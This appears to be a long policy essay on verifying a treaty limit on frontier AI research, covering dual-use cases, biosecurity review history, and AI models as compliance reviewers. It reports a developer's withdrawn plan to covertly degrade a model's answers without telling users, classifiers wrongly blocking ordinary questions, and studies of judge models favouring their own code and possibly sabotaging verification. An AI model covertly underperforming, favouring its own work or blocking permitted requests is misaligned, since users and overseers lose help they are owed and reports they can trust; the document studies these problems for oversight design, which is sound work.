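Inference means running a finished model to get answers. One common way to make it cheaper is to store each of the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16. A model with 70 billion numbers then takes up 35 gigabytes instead of 140, so it needs fewer chips. The code clearly shows that this changes how the model runs and adds nothing to what it has learned.

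But reinforcement learning also uses inference, because the model has to write many attempts at each task before the program can score them. Suppose that writing attempts takes 80% of the chip time in such training, and a new method halves the cost of writing them. Relative to the old cost, the whole training now costs:

0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6

The same chips can therefore do two-thirds more training. A company that uses AI agents as researchers benefits twice, because the agents also run on inference.

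Scheduler logs, together with the code version for each job, show which jobs use the faster method. If only customer-facing jobs use it, the work is permitted under the rule assumed here, though *Article VIII* of MIRI's draft might still forbid it. But the logs cover only past use, and an engineer could later add the method to the training program. A reviewer should therefore approve a particular use and keep checking it, rather than clear the code permanently.

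### A coding benchmark

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks with a program that marks the answers. Governments would need such tests to enforce any limit based on what models can do. But reinforcement learning needs the same kind of automatically marked task to train models. Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere released SWE-bench in 2023 to test whether models could fix real faults in public software, and by the end of 2024 other researchers had built training sets on the same pattern.

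The same benchmark files can be used to test a model or to train it. The experiment history distinguishes the two uses well, because only training changes the model's weights. A test with 500 tasks and four attempts at each takes 2,000 attempts. Training on those tasks might use 64 attempts at each and go through the set 20 times, for a total of 640,000 attempts, and the run ends by saving a new version of the model.

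Complete records would help more with this case than with the other four. They still wouldn't settle how a benchmark will be used later, because outsiders can train on it once it is published. Even if nobody trains on it, its scores help engineers decide which of their ideas to keep.

### A specialised scientific model

Biologists write proteins as strings of letters, so a program built to predict missing words can learn to predict missing parts of a protein with fairly little change. The code for the two kinds of model may therefore look much alike. A reviewer can tell them apart more easily from the data manifest, since a model trained only on proteins cannot write software.

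Reviewers cannot tell scientific models from frontier ones by size. ESM3, a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by its developers' figures, slightly more than MIRI's draft would allow for any model. An exemption for science would let some very large runs go ahead, and engineers would learn things from them that also apply to language models. Other scientific models are general language models with extra training on research papers, and for those even the data manifest does little to show whether the work is permitted. Reviewers would still have doubts about intent, such as whether a laboratory is using its protein project to test methods that it plans to use in a frontier model.

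### Anthropic's attempt with Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to automate part of this distinction. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable publicly available model, with several classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check the model's conversations for certain subjects. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), and "frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model). Examples of the last were building pretraining pipelines, building the systems that spread training over many chips, and designing AI chips.

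Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers, whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected. It was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models, but Anthropic argued that a technical barrier would also stop people who ignore the terms.

Anthropic at first hid this barrier from users. When a request triggered one of the other classifiers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it, and the user saw a notice. Fable 5 would still answer a request about frontier development, but Anthropic would deliberately make the model less effective without telling the user. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. The passage listed three methods: altering the prompt, shifting the model's internal activity in a chosen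 direction as it answered, and retraining a small set of its parameters. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but gave no figure for how often they would be applied correctly.

The passage was on page 13 of a 319-page document, and researchers found it within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the critics included safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it helped people who say labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, a former co-lead of Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, complained that people working on AI for cancer or Alzheimer's would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

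Others objected that the boundary was unclear. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) describes training a custom search-ranking model for a small travel app. Ready notes that the kind of image model the app adapts was a frontier research project five years earlier. If Claude gave bad advice about the app's training code, Ready would not know whether the model was confused, the problem couldn't be solved, or a hidden limit had taken effect. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for the other subjects.

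Late on June 10, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that Opus 4.8 would visibly take over flagged requests. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be harder to get around. With a hidden safeguard, the company said, it could target requests more narrowly, release the model sooner and raise very few false alarms.

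Mowshowitz accepts that reasoning but thinks the conclusion was plainly wrong, because hidden limits make everyone who gets an odd answer about machine learning suspect sabotage, including the great majority whose requests did not trigger the limits. Mowshowitz thinks a visible safeguard would do less harm even if it acted ten times as often. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

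Anthropic had thus accepted more false alarms in return for openness. In the revised system card, it admits that it put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and promises to improve precision, the share of flagged requests that belong to the target category. The most vivid false alarm came from the biology classifier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus 4.8, though the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

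In mid-October 2026 the safeguard was still active. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, describes the target as a narrow set of tasks, such as distributed training infrastructure, the design of AI chips, and kernels for certain non-standard chips. A kernel is a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a chip. The same kernel can often serve both training and inference, so even this short list includes dual-use work.

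It is unclear whether the frontier-development safeguard remains in Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, describes the model's safeguards as covering cybersecurity and biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also finds that the public model differs from the restricted one mainly in those two fields. But the summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 mentioned only those fields too, and the help page shows that the safeguard was active in that model, so it may well be active in Fable 5.2.

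According to the help page, as of September 2026, Anthropic had its lowest false alarm rates in frontier LLM development, biology and distillation, and it charges customers for requests that those classifiers block before any answer begins. Biology is a surprising inclusion, because the same page advises professional biologists not to use the model. Both can be true if Anthropic counts a false alarm only when a classifier blocks something it was not meant to block. Blocking a toxicologist's legitimate question about toxins would then count as correct, because the classifier targets dual-use biology rather than weapons work. A treaty reviewer could reach a low error rate in the same way, under a rule broad enough to make nearly every flag correct. That error rate would not reflect the harm to researchers whose legitimate work was flagged.

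### Judging a request and judging a project

Fable's classifiers run before or during the model's answer and use what is in the conversation, including files, search results and the model's memory as well as the user's last message. They still have to predict what the user will do next. Someone at a frontier laboratory and someone at a travel start-up could ask the same question about how to keep a training job running after a machine fails.

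A compliance reviewer would examine work that a known organisation had already done. It could see how many chips the code ran on, which data it used, who started the job and what the team did with the result. It could also spend a day on one case and ask for more records. These advantages should make it considerably more accurate than a request classifier, though nobody has measured the difference.

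The automated reviewer would also need to be more accurate than Fable's classifier. When the classifier is wrong, someone gets a somewhat weaker answer from an older model, whereas a wrong finding against a declared organisation could start a dispute between governments. The reviewer's mistakes would also be harder to learn from. Anthropic asks users to report requests that it blocked wrongly, and it can adjust the classifier within days. An inspected laboratory would have reason to contest every finding, including the correct ones, so its complaints would be less useful for finding the reviewer's real errors.

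Anthropic also had a commercial interest in where it drew the line, since it was limiting the help its competitors could get. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, instead proposed that the laboratory with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could (Fortune, 2026). Under Howard's rule, an inspector would mainly have to check who was using the model, much as with the waiting periods that Amodei favours. The rule would not restrict research that uses other models.

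### How reviewers of dual-use biology have fared

Biologists and their funders have had to tell prohibited work from permitted work for longer than AI researchers have. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites a comparison by the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is easy to see and has few other uses, but the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI code is more like the fermenter, because the same code can serve both permitted and prohibited research.

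By 2011, two teams, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, first recommended that journals leave key details out of the papers. In March 2012, after considering revised versions of both papers and further evidence, the board approved the Wisconsin paper unanimously and the Rotterdam paper by 12 votes to 6. The six who voted against the Rotterdam paper had read the same text and heard the same briefings as the majority.

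The US government's first general policy on dual-use research of concern covered 15 dangerous germs and toxins and seven kinds of experimental effect, such as making a germ more harmful or resistant to treatment. Reviewers could easily check whether a project used a listed germ or toxin, but they needed judgment to decide whether the work could reasonably be expected to have one of the seven effects.

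A 2017 federal framework added a special review for projects "reasonably anticipated" to create or use enhanced pandemic pathogens. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the health department had not set a standard for interpreting that phrase. An AI reviewer would have similar trouble with *Article VIII*'s "would improve model capabilities", because applying either phrase requires predicting what the research will produce.

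A 2022 dispute over a virus experiment was about what a reviewer should compare the result with. Researchers at Boston University had put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice infected with it, compared with 100% for the early strain and none for Omicron. The university argued that the team had made nothing more dangerous, because the hybrid was less deadly than the early strain. But the hybrid was far deadlier than Omicron. An official at the federal institute that funded some of the laboratory's work said that the team should have discussed the experiment with the institute first. The same argument could arise over a training method that improves on a laboratory's old model but not on the best model elsewhere, so an AI rule should state which baseline to use.

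In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that merged the earlier ones and covered many more pathogens. It divided risky research into two categories, with stricter federal review for work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Researchers would first assess their own projects, then a committee at their institution would review them, and then the funding agency would. Institutions had until May 6, 2025, to prepare.

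On May 5, 2025, the day before that deadline, President Trump signed an executive order to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in certain countries and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The order covered work with significant potential consequences that either seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes. It gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, and the office missed the deadline. The government had decided to rewrite the policy's definitions before they took effect, after institutions had spent a year training reviewers on them.

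Few studies have measured how often experts disagree about dual-use biology, but disagreement in ordinary grant review, a different task, has been measured better. In 2018, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reported an experiment in which 43 experienced reviewers rated 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health. Ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of different applications. This probably overstates how much reviewers usually disagree, because all the applications had eventually won funding, and reviewers find it hard to rank applications of similar quality. But experts in dual-use review would also be judging close cases, so a verification body should expect them to disagree often. It should have at least two experts judge the same cases independently to measure how often they do.

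### Lists of allowed work

The cheapest remedy is a list of work that anyone may do without asking. Ready's complaint suggests why one would help, since Anthropic said that its safeguards should not affect the vast majority of AI research but never gave a clear line. A list that exempts "safety research" by name would be of little use, because RLHF would qualify and teams could relabel other work. Entries based on facts in the records would work better. For example, a list could allow:

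- tests that leave a model's numbers unchanged
- inference improvements used only by jobs that serve customers
- training below a stated number of FLOP on scientific data alone

The first entry would permit the coding benchmark, and the second would permit the inference saving. The third would permit smaller protein models, but ESM3 would exceed any sensible size limit. The list would also permit the interpretability tool, but it would not settle how to treat the chart the tool produced. An exemption for an activity should therefore still require the laboratory to report any discovery that the agreement restricts.

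### Advance rulings

A laboratory could ask the verification body about work that is not on the list before starting it. Similarly, a taxpayer in the United States can describe a planned transaction to the Internal Revenue Service and ask for a private letter ruling on how the law applies. The ruling generally binds the agency if the taxpayer described the facts accurately, but other taxpayers cannot rely on it as a precedent.

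An AI ruling would need to state the method, the data, the largest permitted run and the models that may use the result. For change 4,812, the ruling might let the laboratory skip backward passes when training its medical model, in runs of up to 10²² FLOP, but forbid it from adding the new setting to any program that trains general language models. The reviewer would then only have to check that the runs stayed within the ruling, which is much easier than predicting whether the method would work at frontier scale.

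As with registered plans, an AI system would have to handle most requests, because committees are too slow. Laboratories would also have to reveal plans they would rather keep secret. And every ruling helps a dishonest applicant learn where the boundary is. Anthropic cited the same difficulty in defence of hidden limits.

That difficulty could be easier to manage with rulings than with a public chatbot. Anyone can send Claude a hundred slightly different requests, but a declared organisation would have to identify itself each time it asked for a ruling, and the verification body would notice if a laboratory asked about a hundred versions of the same project. Hiding the boundary would also be unfair in an agreement that punishes violations, because researchers could not know how to comply. The verification body could publish the rule and the reasoning behind its rulings while keeping the reviewer's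 detection methods confidential.

### A monitored middle category

Some research will be useful enough to allow but risky enough to need oversight. MIRI's draft classes such work as controlled research, which may continue under monitoring. Monitoring could include more detailed logs, notice before any large increase in scale, and a ban on moving code into frontier projects without a new ruling. Our RLHF project belongs in this class, as does the work of an interpretability team that has found a way to train models more cheaply.

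Anthropic has adopted a version of this idea for biology, using information about who is asking when the question alone is ambiguous. Its classifiers cannot separate dangerous from legitimate questions about virology or toxicology precisely enough, so it blocks most of them in Fable. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical work can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards.

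Knowing who is asking helps less in AI, because the organisations with the best reasons to do dual-use research are often the frontier laboratories themselves. A middle category of monitored projects may also grow too large. An official risks more by clearing a project that turns out badly than by monitoring a harmless one, so a cautious official would tend to monitor nearly everything. Monitoring also doesn't slow research down much. If a monitored project finds a more efficient training method, the laboratory will know the method even if the ruling restricts its use.

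### Judging a pattern of work

A reviewer could also look at months of work together before judging any single change. If an interpretability team found idle units and then did one run with smaller layers, it might be checking that the finding was real. Ten runs of increasing size, each compared with the company's main model, would look like a search for a cheaper training method. A protein team that tests every version of its model on general writing and programming tasks would raise a similar question, even if each test seemed reasonable at the time.

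This is the best remedy for cases that depend on later use, as long as that use happens inside the same organisation. It could not have linked the work on induction heads to H3, for example. It is also slow, because the pattern may become clear only after the team has made the discovery the agreement was meant to prevent. And a reviewer that looks for patterns will sometimes find one in the work of a team that was just following its curiosity. As with a single change, people should therefore hear the team's explanation before calling the pattern a violation.

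### Whether the line can be drawn

Sceptics can argue that all these remedies only postpone the difficulty. In several of the five cases, the answer depended on what someone would do later, which no record contains. The boundary also moves, as it did within five years for Ready's image models. Work to make models safer often makes them more useful too, so a strict rule would stop some of the research its supporters most want, while a lenient one would let a laboratory do much of its capability research by labelling it safety work. On this view, the written rule matters little compared with who decides the borderline cases.

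Defenders of a research restriction can argue that it is useful even if the grey zone is wide, because some work is clearly prohibited and some is clearly permitted. A laboratory that trains a new general model on ten thousand chips, using an algorithm missing from the catalogue, cannot plausibly claim to be maintaining an old product. Testing a finished model without changing it is clearly permitted. The rule can work if the most dangerous projects are clear cases and the agreement has a fair procedure for the doubtful ones.

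Daley describes a similar argument over nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not scientific findings. Daley warns that opponents of an AI agreement could likewise present every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify it, and that some of their objections will be sound and others excuses.

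The two governments never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which were hard to identify. Both countries kept testing underground for more than a quarter of a century. Negotiators on AI could similarly restrict only the clear cases, and the agreement might still be worth having, but laboratories would probably move their effort into whatever it leaves out. RLHF and cheaper inference are in the grey zone, and both have contributed a good deal to recent progress. A research restriction with a wide grey zone could therefore slow frontier AI, but probably not stop it unless the agreement also limited the chips available for grey-zone work.

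## Choosing the reviewing model and measuring its errors

Even a finding of a clear violation is weak evidence unless both governments trust the model that made it. Suppose an American model flags a Chinese laboratory for using a banned training method. China can reply that an American company trained the model and may have biased it. If a Chinese model then clears the laboratory, the United States can make the same complaint.

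A neutral inspector would solve this problem, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) considers it extremely difficult to find or create one that all the major powers would trust. Governments would probably have to choose among a model that both sides inspect, a separate model for each side, and an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

### Whose model should review

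Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries could jointly design an AI system, an "Evaluations Bot", to test each other's models. Joint design could make each country more confident that the system was competent and had no hidden function for leaking secrets. Countries could build a compliance reviewer in the same way.

Inspectors would need to see the training data and code as well as the finished model, because nobody can yet work out everything a model will do from its weights. They would also need to re-run parts of the training to confirm that this data and code produced the model. Each side would therefore learn a good deal about the other's methods. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that some verification work could uncover unknown properties of models and so advance a rival's capabilities.

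If each side used its own model, neither would have to accept the other's verdict. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar arrangement for monitoring how people use AI systems. One country writes a classifier and the other runs it. The country running it cannot read the program but can check that it outputs only a minimal verdict. Flagged material can go to a multinational committee whose computers have no outside connection. For research review, the host's own model would read the same records, and people would examine any case that either model flagged.

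Under this arrangement, both models might miss the same violation, and a government might tune its model to flag its rival's work constantly, to embarrass the rival or to see more of its code. Tests on records that both sides know to be clean would expose such tuning.

With an open-weight model, both sides can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same file, then test it as often as they like. But a developer still trained the model, and publishing its weights does not make them easier to interpret. A model good enough to judge frontier research may also be good enough to help do it. Scher lists preventing the spread of such models among the safeguards for an agreement, and publishing a highly capable reviewer would defeat that safeguard. Someone could also manipulate any of these reviewers, and an open-weight one is probably the easiest to manipulate because the inspected side has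 a copy to study.

For governments that deeply distrust each other, separate models are probably the most realistic choice.

### When the reviewer is weaker than the authors

A laboratory's best coding agents may be unreleased, so the reviewer may have to judge work done by a more capable system. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it judges, no statistical correction for the judge's bias can reduce the number of trusted answers needed by more than half. If experts working alone would have to check 1,000 cases to measure something, they would still have to check at least 500 with the judge's help.

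A weaker reviewer might still be useful, because models can find flaws in review that they failed to avoid while writing. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code, each with a security flaw that a formal checker had proved. They identified 70 as vulnerable, a miss rate of 21%. However, these models knew to look for security flaws, whereas a new training method may not resemble anything in the instructions of a reviewer checking for banned research.

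Scher and Thiergart caution that models capable enough for some verification tasks may not be trustworthy, and Scher wants assurance that a reviewer would not try to sabotage verification. The conflict of interest would be greatest if a model reviewed research on its own successors. If Claude reviewed Anthropic's code, for example, it would be judging work meant to produce the next Claude, much of it done by Claude itself. Anthropic would have trained the reviewer and would benefit from a favourable verdict.

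An agreement could therefore forbid models from reviewing their own maker's research. The host country's reviewer would then have to come from a different company, though a competitor has its own reasons to find fault. None of the experiments described below tested a model on research into its successors, so nobody knows how biased a model would be when reviewing such research.

### Do models favour their own work?

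Favouritism is hard to measure because a model may choose its own answers because they are better. To separate the two, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Using four families of open-weight models, they measured how much more support a family's answers received from its own judge than from the other three. The difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points across the four families, and was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. A cruder measure had put Qwen's bias at 16 points and shown none for Yi.

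The experiment closest to compliance review had judges give yes-or-no verdicts on one rule at a time. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used programming problems in which each rule was a software test, so the right verdict was known. They counted how often a judge passed a program on a test it had failed. GPT-5 made this mistake about 20 times as often with its own programs as with those of unrelated models, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. For most of the other eleven judges, this ratio was between 1 and 2.2, and for two it was below 1. In a separate test of instruction-following, taking the majority verdict of five judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

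Hiding the author's name does little to reduce a model's bias toward its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every model in a test of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that revealing who wrote each answer changed the bias by only about 8%. Attribution can matter in code review, though. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated code changes as more correct and less risky when the changes were attributed to them, and approved more insecure code as a result. The effect on approvals was strongest when the code appeared as the model's own earlier turn in the conversation, so a compliance reviewer should start each case in a new conversation.

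Putting all code into a uniform style may help more. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), one Claude model chose its own solutions to short programming problems over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other judges chose Claude's about 64% of the time. When the code was put into a uniform style, no judge showed a significant preference for its own. A verification body could standardise code before the first reading, but the reviewer would need the original later because its comments are evidence of what the project was for.

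Some apparent favouritism may be a difference in strictness. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had three AI agents score 117 AI-written papers. The strictest and most lenient agents differed by an average of 2.8 points, and this difference affected scores more than any tendency to favour their own papers. Governments could easily mistake such a gap for national bias. They could reduce the gap by adjusting each model to flag the same share of a common set of permitted records.

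### Does the same model give the same answer twice?

An accused government would probably ask for the review to be run again, and the second run might give a different answer. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison with the same model version and instructions. Between runs, 21.2% of the verdicts changed, even though the model ran at "temperature zero", a setting meant to make it always choose the most probable next token. The total score moved by only about one point out of 100, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

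The changes were concentrated in close cases. Repeating the test changed 43% of verdicts on pairs scored as ties in another run, but only about 5% on pairs with a clear winner in that run. Other models are steadier. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured changes ranging from 0.13% of verdicts for Claude Haiku to 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with about 40% on close calls.

Repeated readings can show which verdicts are unstable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested two small, older models 50 times on each question. On average, 11 readings were enough for the majority verdict to match the 50-reading verdict with 95% probability. A compliance reviewer could read each flagged case 11 times and report the split, since a flag in 6 of 11 readings is much weaker evidence than a flag in all 11.

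But a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Yorke's judge became much more consistent when it gave a verdict without reasoning first, partly because it declared far more ties. A compliance reviewer could likewise become very consistent by marking every difficult case "unclear".

### When different models make the same mistake

Using several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including American, Chinese and French ones, on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli measured how strongly their errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the models always err together. For k judges with an average correlation of ρ:

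effective independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models' votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Better models do not necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would by chance. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

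Suppose two governments' compliance models each miss 5% of violations. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same violation only 0.25% of the time. With a correlation of 0.56, the figure is:

0.05² + (0.56 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.029, or 2.9%

The second model would therefore catch fewer than half of the violations the first missed. The correlation for compliance review is unknown and could be higher or lower than for these simpler tasks.

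Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small open-weight models to six frontier models doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups tended to err on different questions. But the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models alone (91.5% versus 93.3%). An open-weight model might therefore be most useful as an extra reader whose objections send a case to people, rather than as an equal voter on the verdict.

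### How many flags would be correct

Even an accurate reviewer will raise mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose it reads 10,000 runs a week, of which 10 are prohibited. It catches 95% of the prohibited runs and wrongly flags 2% of the permitted ones:

- correct flags: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false alarms: 9,990 × 0.02 = about 200

The reviewer judges roughly 98% of all runs correctly, but only 9.5 of its about 209 flags are correct. An official who treated every flag as a violation would be wrong about 95% of the time.

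Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% reduces false alarms to about 10 a week, so roughly half the flags are correct. If each flag takes an expert an hour, the weekly work falls from about 209 hours to about 20. The table also shows results for rarer violations.

| Prohibited runs per week | False alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 9.5 | 200 | 1 in 22 |
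| 10 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | About half |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.95 | 10 | About 1 in 12 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 10 | None |

At the lower rate, a laboratory that fully complied would still receive about ten mistaken flags a week. A flag should therefore start an inquiry, and people should decide whether it is correct before anyone accuses the laboratory.

The verification body could lower the false alarm rate to 0.1% by making the reviewer more cautious about flagging runs, but the reviewer would then probably miss more violations. The body could instead have a second model re-read the flagged runs. To cut the rate from 2% to 0.1%, that model would have to clear 95% of the false alarms, which would be difficult if the two models tended to make the same mistakes.

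Scher and Thiergart think a high miss rate could be acceptable in a classifier that monitors how people use AI models, because a serious violation would probably involve many queries and finding even one would have major consequences. A research project with hundreds of runs also gives the reviewer many chances to catch a violation, though these chances are not independent. The argument does not apply to false alarms, which add up as the reviewer reads more.

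### Measuring misses with seeded tests

Once the reviewer is in use, people's rulings on its flags will show how many were false alarms. Misses are much harder to count. In the example, the reviewer misses an average of one prohibited run every two weeks, among nearly 9,800 cleared runs a week. If experts re-read a random sample of 500 cleared runs each week, each sample would have only about a 1 in 40 chance of including a missed violation. Random samples help keep experts alert, but they can't measure a miss rate this low.

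A seeded test can, because the testers know which cases are prohibited. Suppose a verification body mixes five known violations into the real records each week for 12 weeks, and the reviewer catches all 60. If its true miss rate were 5%, the chance of a perfect score would be:

0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046, or about 4.6%

With no misses in 60 cases, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5%. A single miss would raise that limit to about 8%, and showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 cases without a miss. Showing that the false alarm rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 permitted cases with none wrongly flagged. If an expert needed an hour to confirm that each case was permitted, preparing them would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work.

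These limits hold only for violations like the ones seeded. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors of four types, from subtle to blatant, in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They kept a clean copy of each paper to measure false alarms. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 80% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers but only 18% of the misused citations. A test with only numerical errors would have greatly overestimated the model's ability to find errors.

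The choice of model mattered most. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Longer instructions raised Claude's score to 53%. AI systems both planted the errors and judged whether the reviewers had found them. Zubeldia and colleagues compared those judgments with a person's on only one paper, and a treaty test would need much more human checking.

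Seeds for a research restriction are also awkward to make, because inventing a new banned method to test the reviewer would itself be banned research. Testers could instead use a laboratory's archives, which contain work on frontier methods that was legal before the agreement but would now be forbidden. They could remove those methods from the catalogue of known methods and see whether the reviewer flagged them as new. But some will have become public since then, and the reviewer may recognise them from its training, so methods the laboratory has kept secret would make a better test.

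Seeded records must also look real to the reviewer without corrupting the real ones. After checking the laboratory's records against the signed ledger, the reviewing program could add the seeded records, along with matching entries in the experiment tracker and scheduler log. It would then have to withdraw any flags on the seeded records before those flags reached the officials who handle violations.

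### A credible joint trial

Two rival governments could test all this before relying on it. Each would supply archived records from one of its laboratories. Because the records would be old, no result could lead to an accusation, and any leaked methods would be less valuable.

Experts from each side would secretly choose violations and disguise them in the other side's records, at several levels of subtlety, because each side has a strong motive to find the other's blind spots. If the model caught all 60 cases of each of five types of violation, that would support a miss rate below about 5% for each type and 1% for the whole mixture. Experts from both countries would also independently label permitted cases before seeing any model's verdict. The organisers should report separately the cases on which the experts disagreed, because leaving them out would make the test too easy.

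Every candidate model would then read the same cases several times, and these would include work by both countries' coding agents. The organisers could then compare the models' judgments, as Awuni and colleagues did, to see whether either side's model was lenient towards its own country's code. They should count each project once, however many runs it contains and however many models judge it. Hossain and colleagues found that treating every model's vote as separate evidence produced a false significant result in up to 28% of their comparisons. A group of human experts should take the same test, so that governments can compare the AI reviewer with human review, the alternative they would have.

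Both governments would need to set the passing mark before seeing the results. The mark doesn't have to be close to perfect. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the worse a race to superintelligence would be for everyone, compared with cooperation, the less reliable verification has to be for cooperation to make sense. This argument will persuade a government that fears the race, but a government that expects to win will want a much stricter test.

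Someone would also have to keep the seeded cases secret and repeat the tests. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and a version with staff from both countries could do this work. They also want audit findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true. For an AI reviewer, that would mean a new trial whenever its model or instructions changed, or the inspected laboratories began using much more capable agents.

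## Research kept out of the records

Passing a joint trial would show that an AI reviewer can judge the records it receives, but the reviewer cannot judge research left out of them. Such research could happen inside a declared organisation, where inspectors know the buildings, chips and staff and can check whether the logs account for them. It could also happen at an undisclosed site, which inspectors would have to find first.

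### Matching the logs against chips, power and people

A declared organisation can leave a run out of its experiment tracker, but the run still uses chips, electricity and staff time. Inspectors can add up the resources used by the logged runs and compare the total with what the site used.

A site with 100,000 H100 chips has 16.8 million chip-hours available in a week. Suppose the scheduler log lists jobs that used 15.1 million chip-hours, idle chips account for 1.2 million, and repairs took up 0.4 million. That leaves 100,000 chip-hours unexplained. The inspectors would want to know which chips those hours belong to. A gap spread over the whole site is probably a counting error, but if the same 600 chips are missing from the log all week, someone may be using them for a project.

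This comparison is of little use if the organisation supplies all the figures, because it can make them agree. Electricity use is a more independent check, since the power company or the inspectors can own the meter. A chip used for training draws several times as much power as an idle one, so the meter would show if a hall full of chips reported as idle was in heavy use. Scher also suggests classifying jobs by their power draw and memory use, and notes that cloud companies already offer tools to detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. Such a classifier might distinguish training from inference, but it would rarely distinguish a banned experiment from a permitted one, because both can load a chip in the same way.

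Staff time is harder to measure. Payroll and door records show who was at work, and the code history shows what they produced. If six training specialists come in every day for two months and save almost no code, an inspector should ask what they are doing. There may be an innocent explanation, since researchers also read, think and give up on ideas. Scher's stricter options include monitoring software on work devices and secured offices where researchers cannot bring personal devices. Many people would find these measures hard to accept. For AI agents, the closest equivalent to a timesheet is the inference log. Inference uses chip-hours, so it belongs in the same accounts as other chip use.

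### Experiments too small to show up in the totals

Small experiments are lost in these totals. Suppose a team wants to test a new training method with 10²¹ FLOP of computation. Eight H100s, each running at 40% of its top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need:

10²¹ / (8 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 312,500 seconds, or about 3.6 days

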